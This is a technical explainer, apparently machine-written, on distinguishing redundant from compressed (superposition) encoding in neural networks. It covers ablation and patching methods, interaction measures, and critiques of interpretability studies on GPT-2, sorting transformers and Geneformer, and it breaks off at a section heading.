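# Telling redundant encoding from compressed encoding in neural networks

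## Two ways to spread a feature over many parts

A neural network can spread information over many of its parts through redundant or compressed encoding. In a redundant encoding, several parts hold the same information about a feature, and each could supply it alone. In a compressed encoding, the network packs more features than it has dimensions into shared parts, so each part holds pieces of several features. In both cases, features and parts no longer match one to one, and researchers call the encoding "distributed". The difference matters when researchers study a network by removing, swapping or pushing on one part at a time, because such tests mislead in different ways when a copy survives elsewhere and when the tested part also serves other features.

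The word "distributed" has covered both redundant and compressed encoding since the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted distributed schemes with local ones, which give each entity its own computing element. In a distributed scheme, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. A network can satisfy either half of that definition without the other.

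### Activations, directions and readouts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. The activations of d neurons form a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

Much of the research on removing and swapping parts concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and every later layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between attention layers work on each position separately. The heads in a layer run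 in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head and leave the others in place.

This design allows both kinds of encoding. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so two heads can contribute the same information. The stream is also narrow compared with the MLP layers that write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding neurons outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

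A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that later computation can use, such as the text being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space. If feature i has the value f_i and the direction w_i, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept in every model, but the arguments about compression depend on it only for the features in question.

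A linear readout recovers a feature by taking the inner product of h with a readout direction v. The result has two parts:

v·h = (v·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v·w_j) f_j

The first term is the signal. The sum is cross-talk from every other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v. If all the feature directions are perpendicular to each other, reading along w_i gives no cross-talk. Otherwise, a later layer can often suppress the cross-talk with a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

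A successful readout does not show that the network has the feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, imagines a layer with one neuron for every pairing of a colour and a shape. A linear probe (a readout that a researcher trains from outside) would detect "red" without error by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. But Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that the layer has a "red" feature.

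### Ablation, patching, steering and mutual information

Ablation replaces the output of a unit, such as a neuron, head, layer or direction, to see what the network loses. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats these replacements as uncontrolled doses of one intervention, because each removes an amount of signal that depends on the data.

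Activation patching copies a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, which shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, which shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour.

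Steering adds a vector to a network's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour. Researchers often compute this vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses this method in a study of positive and negative valence in language models.

All three methods measure effects on behaviour, whereas mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whether or not the network uses that information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. Before the report, there is one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. A truthful report removes all of it, so the report and the outcome share one bit of mutual information. If the person tosses a second coin to decide what to report, the report removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero. In symbols,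 I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

### How many units per feature, how many features per unit

The encoding of a feature is redundant if two or more units can each provide the feature on its own. These units don't need to have the same activations. For example, two neurons that always take opposite values, one 0 and the other 1, carry the same information.

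An encoding is compressed when more features than dimensions share the same units. In superposition, the form of compression that researchers study most, the features are directions that are not all perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), adopts a definition with two conditions: the direction of every feature in the set must overlap with that of at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a stated error. An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions must overlap once the features outnumber the dimensions. Having more features than dimensions does not guarantee recovery, which depends on which features tend to occur together and on the kind of decoder used.

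A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, even when the network has not compressed those features. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on two neurons, one each, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code. Similarly, one could rotate all the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave identically. This makes single coordinates of the stream poor candidates for units compared with directions.

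A pattern that covers many units is also not necessarily redundant. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, describing work by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, calls a representation "extended" if it uses many units for each item and "superposed" if different items use the same resources. According to the textbook, extended representations resist damage because losing one unit among many should not be catastrophic. That holds only if the remaining units can make up for the loss, and a feature can extend over many units that are all indispensable.

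### Three small codes

Three codes of two neurons each are enough to keep these possibilities apart.

- (a) The copy code holds one feature, x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both neurons equal x.
- (b) In the parity code, each neuron is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The feature is their exclusive-or: it is 1 if exactly one of the neurons is 1, and 0 otherwise.
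- (c) The triangle code holds three features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, present the triangle code as a way to store amounts of red, green and blue in two numbers. The three directions, one per color, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. They are 120 degrees apart, and any two have an inner product of −1/2. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the best arrangement in a plane for three equally important and equally sparse features (a sparse feature is usually zero).

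Suppose red alone is present, at strength 1. The neurons then hold (1, 0), and readouts along the three directions give 1 for red and −1/2 each for green and blue. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. With red and green both at strength 1, the neurons hold (1/2, √3/2) and the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right two colours at half their strength. If all three colours are present equally, their directions cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), as they do when no colour is present, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink of (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same two activations. The code determines the colour uniquely only if no input mixes all three.

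How well a compressed code works also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single neuron encodes two features, with activation f₁ − f₂. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, a decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for only half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

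With these codes in hand it is easy to see that redundancy and compression are independent:

| | No second unit can supply the feature | Several units can each supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Features do not outnumber dimensions | One neuron per feature; the parity code | The copy code |
| Features outnumber dimensions | The triangle code, with at most one colour present and sometimes none | Two attention heads that each write the triangle code |

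In the lower right-hand case, the two heads might write to separate parts of the residual stream. Each head's output would then hold three features in two dimensions, and either head could supply any of the three. Someone who looked at both outputs together would count three features in four dimensions and might conclude that nothing was compressed. Anyone who calls an encoding compressed therefore has to specify whether they mean each head's output or the two combined.

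Redundancy also depends on the inputs, so a claim of redundancy has to specify them. In the triangle code, if some inputs contain no colour, the second neuron is 0 both for red and for no colour, so only the first neuron can identify red. If every input contains exactly one colour, a 0 in the second neuron can only mean red, so either neuron alone can identify red, even though the network's weights are the same.

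The parity code counts as uncompressed as long as the exclusive-or is the only feature in it. If later layers also use each neuron's own value, the two neurons encode three features. This would be compression without superposition, because the exclusive-or would still not be a direction in the activation space and no linear readout could recover it.

Compression is easily mistaken for synergy, which means information that is available only from several units together. The parity code is purely synergistic, because neither neuron alone gives any information about the feature, but the two together determine it. The triangle code packs three features into two neurons, and green and blue each extend over both. But when at most one colour is present, a single neuron is enough to identify each colour. A positive first neuron means red, a positive second neuron means green, and a negative second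 neuron means blue. Packing features together creates synergy only if, for the given inputs and question, one unit is needed to resolve another's ambiguity.

Redundancy and compression are logically independent, but a network has to trade one against the other because spare copies of a feature take up room that could have held other features. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate this trade-off for dropout, a training method that erases a random fraction D of the neurons in each layer. A dense code with no redundancy retains a fraction (1 − D)^N of its capacity after N layers, whereas an error-correcting code can carry a fraction 1 − D through all of them. With 20% dropout and five layers, that is about 33% against 80%. Marshall and Kirchner also examined a trained image network and placed it between these extremes,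 with somewhat more redundancy in its early and late layers than in the middle. They inferred this from how quickly the variance of the activations falls off across principal components. That measure describes a layer as a whole, so it cannot show whether any particular feature is encoded redundantly.

### Composition and superposition

Even without redundancy, "distributed" has at least two meanings. Olah separates them using four example codes for coloured shapes, devised by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in 1989. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has one neuron for every pair, sixteen in all. A second code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so a green square turns on "green" and "square". A dense code numbers the sixteen pairs in binary and needs only four neurons. The fourth code mixes the second and dense codes, so that neurons A and B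 together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

Thorpe arranged his codes on one scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes follow different strategies rather than differing in degree. The eight-neuron code uses composition, in which independent features combine to describe an object. A later neuron can pick out everything green with a weighted sum, and what the network learns about green things carries over to shapes it has not seen in green. The four-neuron code uses superposition, in which unrelated items share neurons. It needs fewer neurons, but a weighted sum cannot select most colours or shapes.

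The two strategies compete for the same capacity. Olah notes that with m bits, a network can store about m features that combine freely, or a number of items exponential in m if they never combine. Sparse features allow a compromise because most of their combinations rarely or never occur, so the network can use the patterns for those combinations to represent something else. This is how the triangle code can work with only two neurons.

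Some authors use "superposition" more loosely. Klindt and colleagues use a formal definition from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, under which a representation is superpositional if the pattern for a combination is the sum of the patterns for its parts. Perpendicular and overlapping features both satisfy this definition, so additivity like that in the elephant-and-ball example is not evidence that there are more features than dimensions.

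A code can use composition or superposition with or without spare copies. Duplicating every neuron in any of Thorpe's codes would not change the angles between its feature directions. We therefore learn little from finding that a feature is distributed. The network may have rotated it away from the neuron axes, built it from components, overlaid it with other features, copied it, or split it so that no part is informative alone. For polysemantic neurons, Shi and colleagues list rotation, redundancy from training noise, and pressure on capacity as competing explanations, and report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

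### What depends on the answer

The most common inference at risk is that a unit is unused because ablating it has little effect. A researcher removes an attention head, sees almost no change in the output, and concludes that the head plays no part in the task. Under redundant encoding, the model may have been using the head while a second unit carried the same information and could replace it. Later units may also change their output after the removal and restore part of what was lost, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues point out that ablation can then understate a component's importance and misattribute what it did.

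Claims about circuits have the same problem. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that carries out a given task. It is faithful if it reproduces the whole network's output when run alone, and complete if it includes all the paths that matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two identical, separate paths whose outputs meet in an OR operation. Either path alone is faithful. Because researchers also prefer small circuits, the usual search favors keeping one path and discarding the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but leads to a wrong prediction about what happens when it is switched off. Measurements at single sites do not reliably expose the error because, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues, they generally cannot show whether a head's effect still holds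 once other parts of the network have changed too.

The distinction matters most in practice when someone deletes a direction to remove a capability, such as knowledge of a dangerous subject. If the network encodes the relevant feature redundantly, the capability can survive in another head, layer or direction, and a test that reads only the deleted direction will miss it. If the encoding is compressed, the deletion also weakens other features. In the triangle code, green and blue each have a component of −1/2 along red's direction, so deleting that direction weakens both. An engineer who finds that the capability persists needs to look for more copies, while one who finds that unrelated abilities have suffered needs a more selective deletion. If both encodings are present, each additional direction deleted to remove another copy may damage more of the features that share it.

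## Removing parts singly and together

Removing one unit can have little visible effect if another unit carries a copy of the same feature. Researchers therefore remove units both separately and together, and compare the damage. The comparison can reveal units that supply a feature interchangeably, but it cannot reveal compression.

### The interaction formula

Let D(A) be the damage from ablating unit A, meaning the network's score when intact minus its score after the ablation. The score might be accuracy, the strength of a readout, or the difference between a language model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) for a right and a wrong answer. The interaction between two units is

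I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

where D(A,B) is the damage from ablating both. A positive interaction means that the joint removal does more damage than the two separate removals added together. A negative interaction means that it does less.

With three or more units, one can still subtract all the single damages from the joint damage, but the result mixes the effects of pairs with those of larger groups. The Möbius formula separates them. For three units it is

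I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

and for any set T it is I(T) = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} D(S), where |T| is the number of units in T and removing nothing does no damage.

Suppose three units hold copies of a feature and any one of them is enough. Removing one or two does no damage, and removing all three does damage 1. Every pair then has an interaction of 0 and the three-way interaction is 1, so a study that stopped at pairs would miss the redundancy. Now suppose that the network needs all three units. Removing any one, two or three of them does damage 1, so each pair has an interaction of −1, and the three-way interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 again. The three-way value therefore cannot distinguish spare units from indispensable ones without the values for singles and pairs. Collecting all of these values soon takes a lot of computation, because n units have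 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 67 million for 26.

### Removals in the small codes

In the copy code, both neurons equal x. Suppose x is 1 and ablation sets a neuron to 0. The damage then depends on how the next layer combines the two copies:

| Readout | Remove neuron 1 | Remove neuron 2 | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the two | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
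| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if the average exceeds 3/4, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The encoding is the same in every row, and each neuron alone carries all the information about x. The interaction measures whether the rest of the network can work with only one copy, so a value of 0 or below does not rule out redundant encoding.

The interaction also depends on the replacement value. Suppose ablation sets a neuron to its mean, 1/2, and the score is the readout's error averaged over both values of x. With the maximum as the readout, removing either neuron raises the error by 1/4 and removing both raises it by 1/2, so the interaction is 0. With zeros as the replacement, the same score gives an interaction of +1/2. The results differ because a neuron fixed at 1/2 still affects the output by raising the maximum when x is 0.

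In the parity code, setting either neuron to 0 reduces accuracy from 1 to 1/2, which is chance. Setting both to 0 also reduces it to 1/2. The damage is 1/2 in all three cases, and the interaction is −1/2 because removing the second neuron does no further damage.

For the triangle code, the damage is the loss in a colour's readout when that colour alone is present at strength 1:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
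|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neuron 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Remove neuron 2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every interaction is 0 because the readout adds the two neurons' contributions. The compression is visible only when one reads across a row. Removing neuron 2 weakens both green and blue, and it leaves the activations at (−1/2, 0) for either colour, so no later layer can distinguish them.

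Removing a neuron can damage several features even when the code is not compressed. In the rotated code that Shi and colleagues describe, two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, and removing either neuron halves the strength of both features. But that code has a direction whose removal affects only one feature, whereas in the triangle code, removing any direction weakens at least two colours.

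Changing the score can also create an interaction. Suppose exactly one colour is present, and the network answers with the colour whose readout is strongest, guessing if there is a tie. On green inputs, removing neuron 1 doesn't change accuracy, removing neuron 2 lowers it by 1/2, and removing both lowers it by 2/3. The interaction for green is now +1/6 instead of 0.

Measuring accuracy can produce the same effect in a large model. Suppose a model favours the right answer by a margin of 1.5 logits, and two heads each add 1 to that margin. The model still answers correctly after losing either head, but not after losing both. Removing the first head, the second head and both therefore lowers accuracy by 0, 0 and 1, as it would for two copies read by a maximum, but lowers the margin by 1, 1 and 2. Either head is enough for the correct answer, but the two may raise the margin for unrelated reasons.

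*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote answers based on prior knowledge when these conflict with the image. Removing all 21 heads changed the answer in some examples, and in 85.5% of those, removing any one head alone did not. Yet single removals lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The study treats the 85.5% as a rate of redundancy, but the drops in margin suggest that many heads each contribute part of the effect, and that the answer changes only when their combined loss crosses a threshold. Reporting the interaction between heads for both answer changes and margins would help to separate the two explanations.

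### Why the sign is easy to misread

Some experiments start with the units switched off and add them back, which reverses the sign of the interaction between two units. With two copies read by a maximum, adding either neuron raises the output by 1, and so does adding both. The interaction, which is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains, is therefore −1, whereas removal gives +1. For parity, adding one neuron produces no gain and adding both produces a gain of 1/2, so the interaction is +1/2 instead of −1/2. The interaction among three units has the same sign under both methods.

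In a larger network, the reversal is exact only if the other units are in the same state in both experiments. Adding a pair to an ablated model may give a different result from removing the pair from an intact model, because other units are missing when the pair is added.

Researchers also attach opposite labels to the same result. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats attention heads as redundant when removing them together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), divides the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects and labels ratios above 1 synergistic and ratios below 1 redundant.

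If removing units together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone, the separate damages overlap, which is the reason for the second usage. But damages also often overlap between units that cannot replace each other. If one head feeds another, removing either breaks the chain, and removing the other then adds no further damage.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Removing two first-layer heads together lowered the model's score by 0.732, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to 2.244. The paper calls the pair strongly redundant and cites the heads' high cosine similarity. But removing at least one of the heads alone must have lowered the score by 1.122 or more, which is worse than removing both. Removing the other head as well therefore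 reversed part of that drop. Spare copies would not normally behave like this, although two heads that have to balance each other might.

"More than additive" and "less than additive" are safer descriptions than "redundant" and "synergistic", provided the study states whether it removed or added units.

### Joint removals in sorting models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a large positive interaction in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Each model had 20 components: four layers, each with four heads and one MLP. Ye trained the models on sequences of three to seven integers and tested them on longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if the whole sequence was right. Other models learned to reverse sequences.

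Ye ranked the components by the accuracy lost after ablating each one alone, and separately by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, which researchers often use as a quick proxy for importance. The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the correlation averaged only 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten random initialisations. Ablating with zeros instead of means gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

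Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if the discrepancy is reversed. In the ten sorting models, 21 of the 35 Bloat heads were in the second layer. The last layer had 17 Hero heads and no Bloats.

Removing the Bloats one at a time from the sorting models lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but the 14 comes from dividing the joint drop by the average single drop rather than by the sum of the single drops. The sorting models had 3.5 Bloat heads each on average. If the joint removals covered all of these, the single drops would add up to about 11 points. The joint drop would then be about four times that sum, and the interaction would be roughly +33 points.

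The models also differed widely. In one, removing a single Bloat slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them all reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, removing one lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them all lowered it by only 14, less than twice as much. Where the joint loss exceeded the sum of the single losses, scoring whole sequences may account for some of the excess, because a weakened model can keep giving the right numbers until it has no margin left.

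Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of the Bloats, but the joint removals suggest that single ablations also understated it in the sorting models. Removing the top two Bloats together lowered sorting performance by 25.4 points, and removing the top two Heroes lowered it by 13.9, though results varied widely between models. For reversal, removing the Heroes had the larger effect, 36.4 points against 10.1 for the Bloats. A disagreement between gradients and single ablations therefore does not show which one is wrong.

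### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use logic gates to describe how a component combines inputs from other components. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. For two inputs, the ideal interactions under removal are −1 for AND, +1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. The copy code gave the same values under its three readouts because a gate describes how the receiving component uses its inputs, whatever they encode.

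To find the gates, Chen and colleagues search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the noising search finds it, to an OR gate if only the denoising search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

Chen and colleagues tested this classification in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. For each receiving component, they removed either one or two randomly chosen connections from the same gate, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a much larger effect for ADDER gates. Removing one connection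 from an OR gate changed little.

The result for single OR connections is weak evidence, because a connection entered that class only if the noising search had missed it. Comparing the effect of removing one connection with the effect of removing two is a better test of the classes. The two searches must also return about the same number of connections, because if one returns many more, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND or OR. The proportions of the three kinds also depend on the search method. A greedy search found similar numbers of each, while a method that learns which connections to mask found many more ADDER connections.

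Chen and colleagues then compared the gates with the known functions of GPT-2's heads in this task. OR gates almost always joined connections from heads with the same function, whereas AND gates typically joined connections from heads with different functions. Disabling a behaviour would require cutting every connection into an OR gate, but only one into each AND gate.

### Every subset of ten heads

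Studying pairs can miss effects that involve three or more units. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove this for the parity of three independent random bits. They keep some inputs and replace the others with random values. The expected output is 1/2 unless all three are kept. The interaction for any pair is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and only the three-way term is non-zero, at +1/2 or −1/2.

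Some standard measures of pairwise interaction therefore give 0 here. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average over cases with and without the third input and give +1/4 or −1/4. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed number per pair cannot distinguish between unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. They limit the theorem to systems of this kind.

The zero also depends on starting with every input missing. Removing inputs from the intact system instead lowers accuracy by 1/2 whether one, two or three are removed, so every pair has an interaction of −1/2. Pairwise removal can therefore detect the dependence that pairwise addition misses.

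Aghilar and colleagues give each unit three numbers instead of one. They measure how much adding the unit reduces the loss for every possible set of other units already present.

- Uniqueness, U, is the smallest gain in any context.
- Redundancy, R, is the gain when the unit is added to an empty context, minus U.
- Synergy, S, is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain in the empty context.

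U, R and S add up to the largest gain. For three-way parity, each input scores U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2. A neuron in the copy code scores R = 1 if the readout is a maximum. If the readout is an average, the neuron always adds 1/2, so it scores U = 1/2 and R = 0 even though another neuron is identical to it. The names come from partial information decomposition, but the quantities measure how a model uses its units, not how much information the units carry.

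Aghilar and colleagues compare the gain from adding a pair of units with the sum of the gains from adding each unit alone, in every context. They record the largest excess as synergy and the largest shortfall as redundancy. Because the experiment adds units, a positive difference means synergy, whereas it would mean redundancy if units were removed. A pair can show both synergy and redundancy, since the largest excess and the largest shortfall may come from different contexts.

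Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repetition. The researchers ran all 1,024 subsets of the ten heads on 30 prompts for each of five random seeds. They replaced each missing head's activation with its mean and measured the logit difference between the two names. Even when all ten heads are replaced, the model's other 134 heads still run, including backup heads that can partly compensate for the missing ones. A second analysis covered 26 heads.

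| Pair of roles | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

In the captions to their ten-head results, Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs within a role as dominated by redundancy, but their figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. The sign convention does not explain the mismatch, because they define both columns as positive amounts, with synergy as the excess gain. In the 26-head analysis, redundancy is slightly larger for both roles, so which is larger depends on which heads are in the set. The high synergy between induction and S-inhibition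 heads is better supported.

The redundancy scores may be unreliable. When Aghilar and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data with a known structure, their estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for pairwise synergy, but only 0.26 for pairwise redundancy.

R also combines the loss of a unit's benefit with the harm the unit does in some contexts. Head 9.6, a name mover, has a gain of 0.153 in the empty context and a smallest gain of −1.214, so its redundancy is about 1.37. If another unit merely supplied the same information, the gain would fall to 0, which accounts for only 0.153 of that redundancy. The remaining 1.214 comes from a context in which adding the head makes the model worse. Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative value as backup behaviour, but a name mover could also do harm by copying the wrong name when the heads that guide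 it are missing.

### Features and heads in a single-cell model

The largest claims of redundancy come from work on Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects was 0.74, and no pair showed synergy.

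Kendiukhov then removed eight sets of three features and measured the effects on features in the last layer, using 200 cells per condition. The ratio averaged 0.59 for the seven sets from a single pathway. Of 5,000 effects on individual later features, 94.1% were less than additive and only seven were more than additive.

Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" to mean that removing features together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone, so these are negative interactions. If the model took the maximum over spare copies, the interactions would have been positive. Kendiukhov calls positive interactions "synergy" and almost never found them. Removing inputs from an AND gate also gives less-than-additive damage, with ideal ratios of joint to summed damage of 1/2 for two inputs and 1/3 for three. The observed ratios lie between those values and the additive value of 1, so they are compatible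 with partial dependence of this kind, although Kendiukhov infers that the model has no gates that require several pathway features at once.

Choosing pairs from the same pathway makes overlapping damage more likely. Kendiukhov labelled each feature by the 50 genes most strongly associated with it, so features with the same label tend to involve the same genes. The 0.74 is therefore an estimate for related features, and the absence of synergy may not hold for pairs from different pathways. The only set of three that crossed pathways had a ratio of 0.56, as low as the others, and accounted for four of the seven more-than-additive effects. One set is too few to show whether sharing a pathway matters. Randomly chosen pairs with similar single effects would provide a comparison.

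Even for related features, there are at least two explanations other than copying. One is that an earlier feature may feed a later one, since each set of three contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that removing a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a DNA-damage feature in layer 5. Adding the effects of removing each of two such features separately would count part of the same effect twice.

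The other explanation is the scale. Kendiukhov measures effects by Cohen's d, which is a mean change divided by a standard deviation. Suppose this is the standard deviation of the changes across cells, and two features have independent effects of equal size. Removing both doubles the mean but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For three features it is 1/√3, or about 0.58. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, even though the features in the calculation do not overlap. Ratios based on raw mean changes would show how much of the apparent redundancy remains.

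*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports another Geneformer experiment, which removed whole attention heads. It ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention patterns recovered known regulatory relationships between genes. It then measured how well the model's scores predicted which genes respond when another gene is suppressed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the result from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant, but removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop.

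Kendiukhov interprets this as distributed redundancy, but showing redundancy requires a joint removal that does substantial damage, and removing the top-ranked heads never did. Those heads may contribute little to this prediction. The baseline of 0.704 is also the figure Kendiukhov reports for attention scores in layer 13. If the experiment measured those scores, removing heads in layer 14 or MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have affected them, because those parts run later. That would explain why both interventions left the result at exactly 0.704.

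### Damage to other tasks

An interaction calculated for one score cannot reveal compression, because the evidence for compression is how a removal affects other features. But removing a unit can also affect many features simply because later computation depends on it. In Kendiukhov's circuit tracing, ablating one early Geneformer feature associated with Golgi organisation changed 8,028 later features.

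Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five language models on six tasks, including arithmetic, indirect object identification (IOI) and science questions. For each task, they identified a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks, set its outputs to zero, and tested the model on all six tasks. On average across tasks and models, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points.

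When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. The broad damage from removing whole components is therefore at least partly due to their size. A whole MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using mostly different neurons within it. To attribute shared damage to compression, a researcher would need to show that it persists when smaller units are removed, and that those units represent more features than they have dimensions.

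## Self-repair after ablation

Removing two units together can show that one unit compensates for the loss of the other, but not whether that unit already held a copy of the feature or changed its output only after the other was removed, as in self-repair. Some self-repair comes from spare sources of the feature, but much of it has other causes, which can make a network look redundant when it is not.

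### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known example of self-repair comes from the IOI task, in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary rather than John as the person who received the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of these heads, the name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to Mary and raise the logit for that name. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from 0.

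Two more classes of attention heads matter for self-repair. Eight backup name movers contribute little in the intact model but more when the name movers are ablated. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote. The usual score for the task is the margin, the logit for Mary minus the logit for John.

### Direct and total effects

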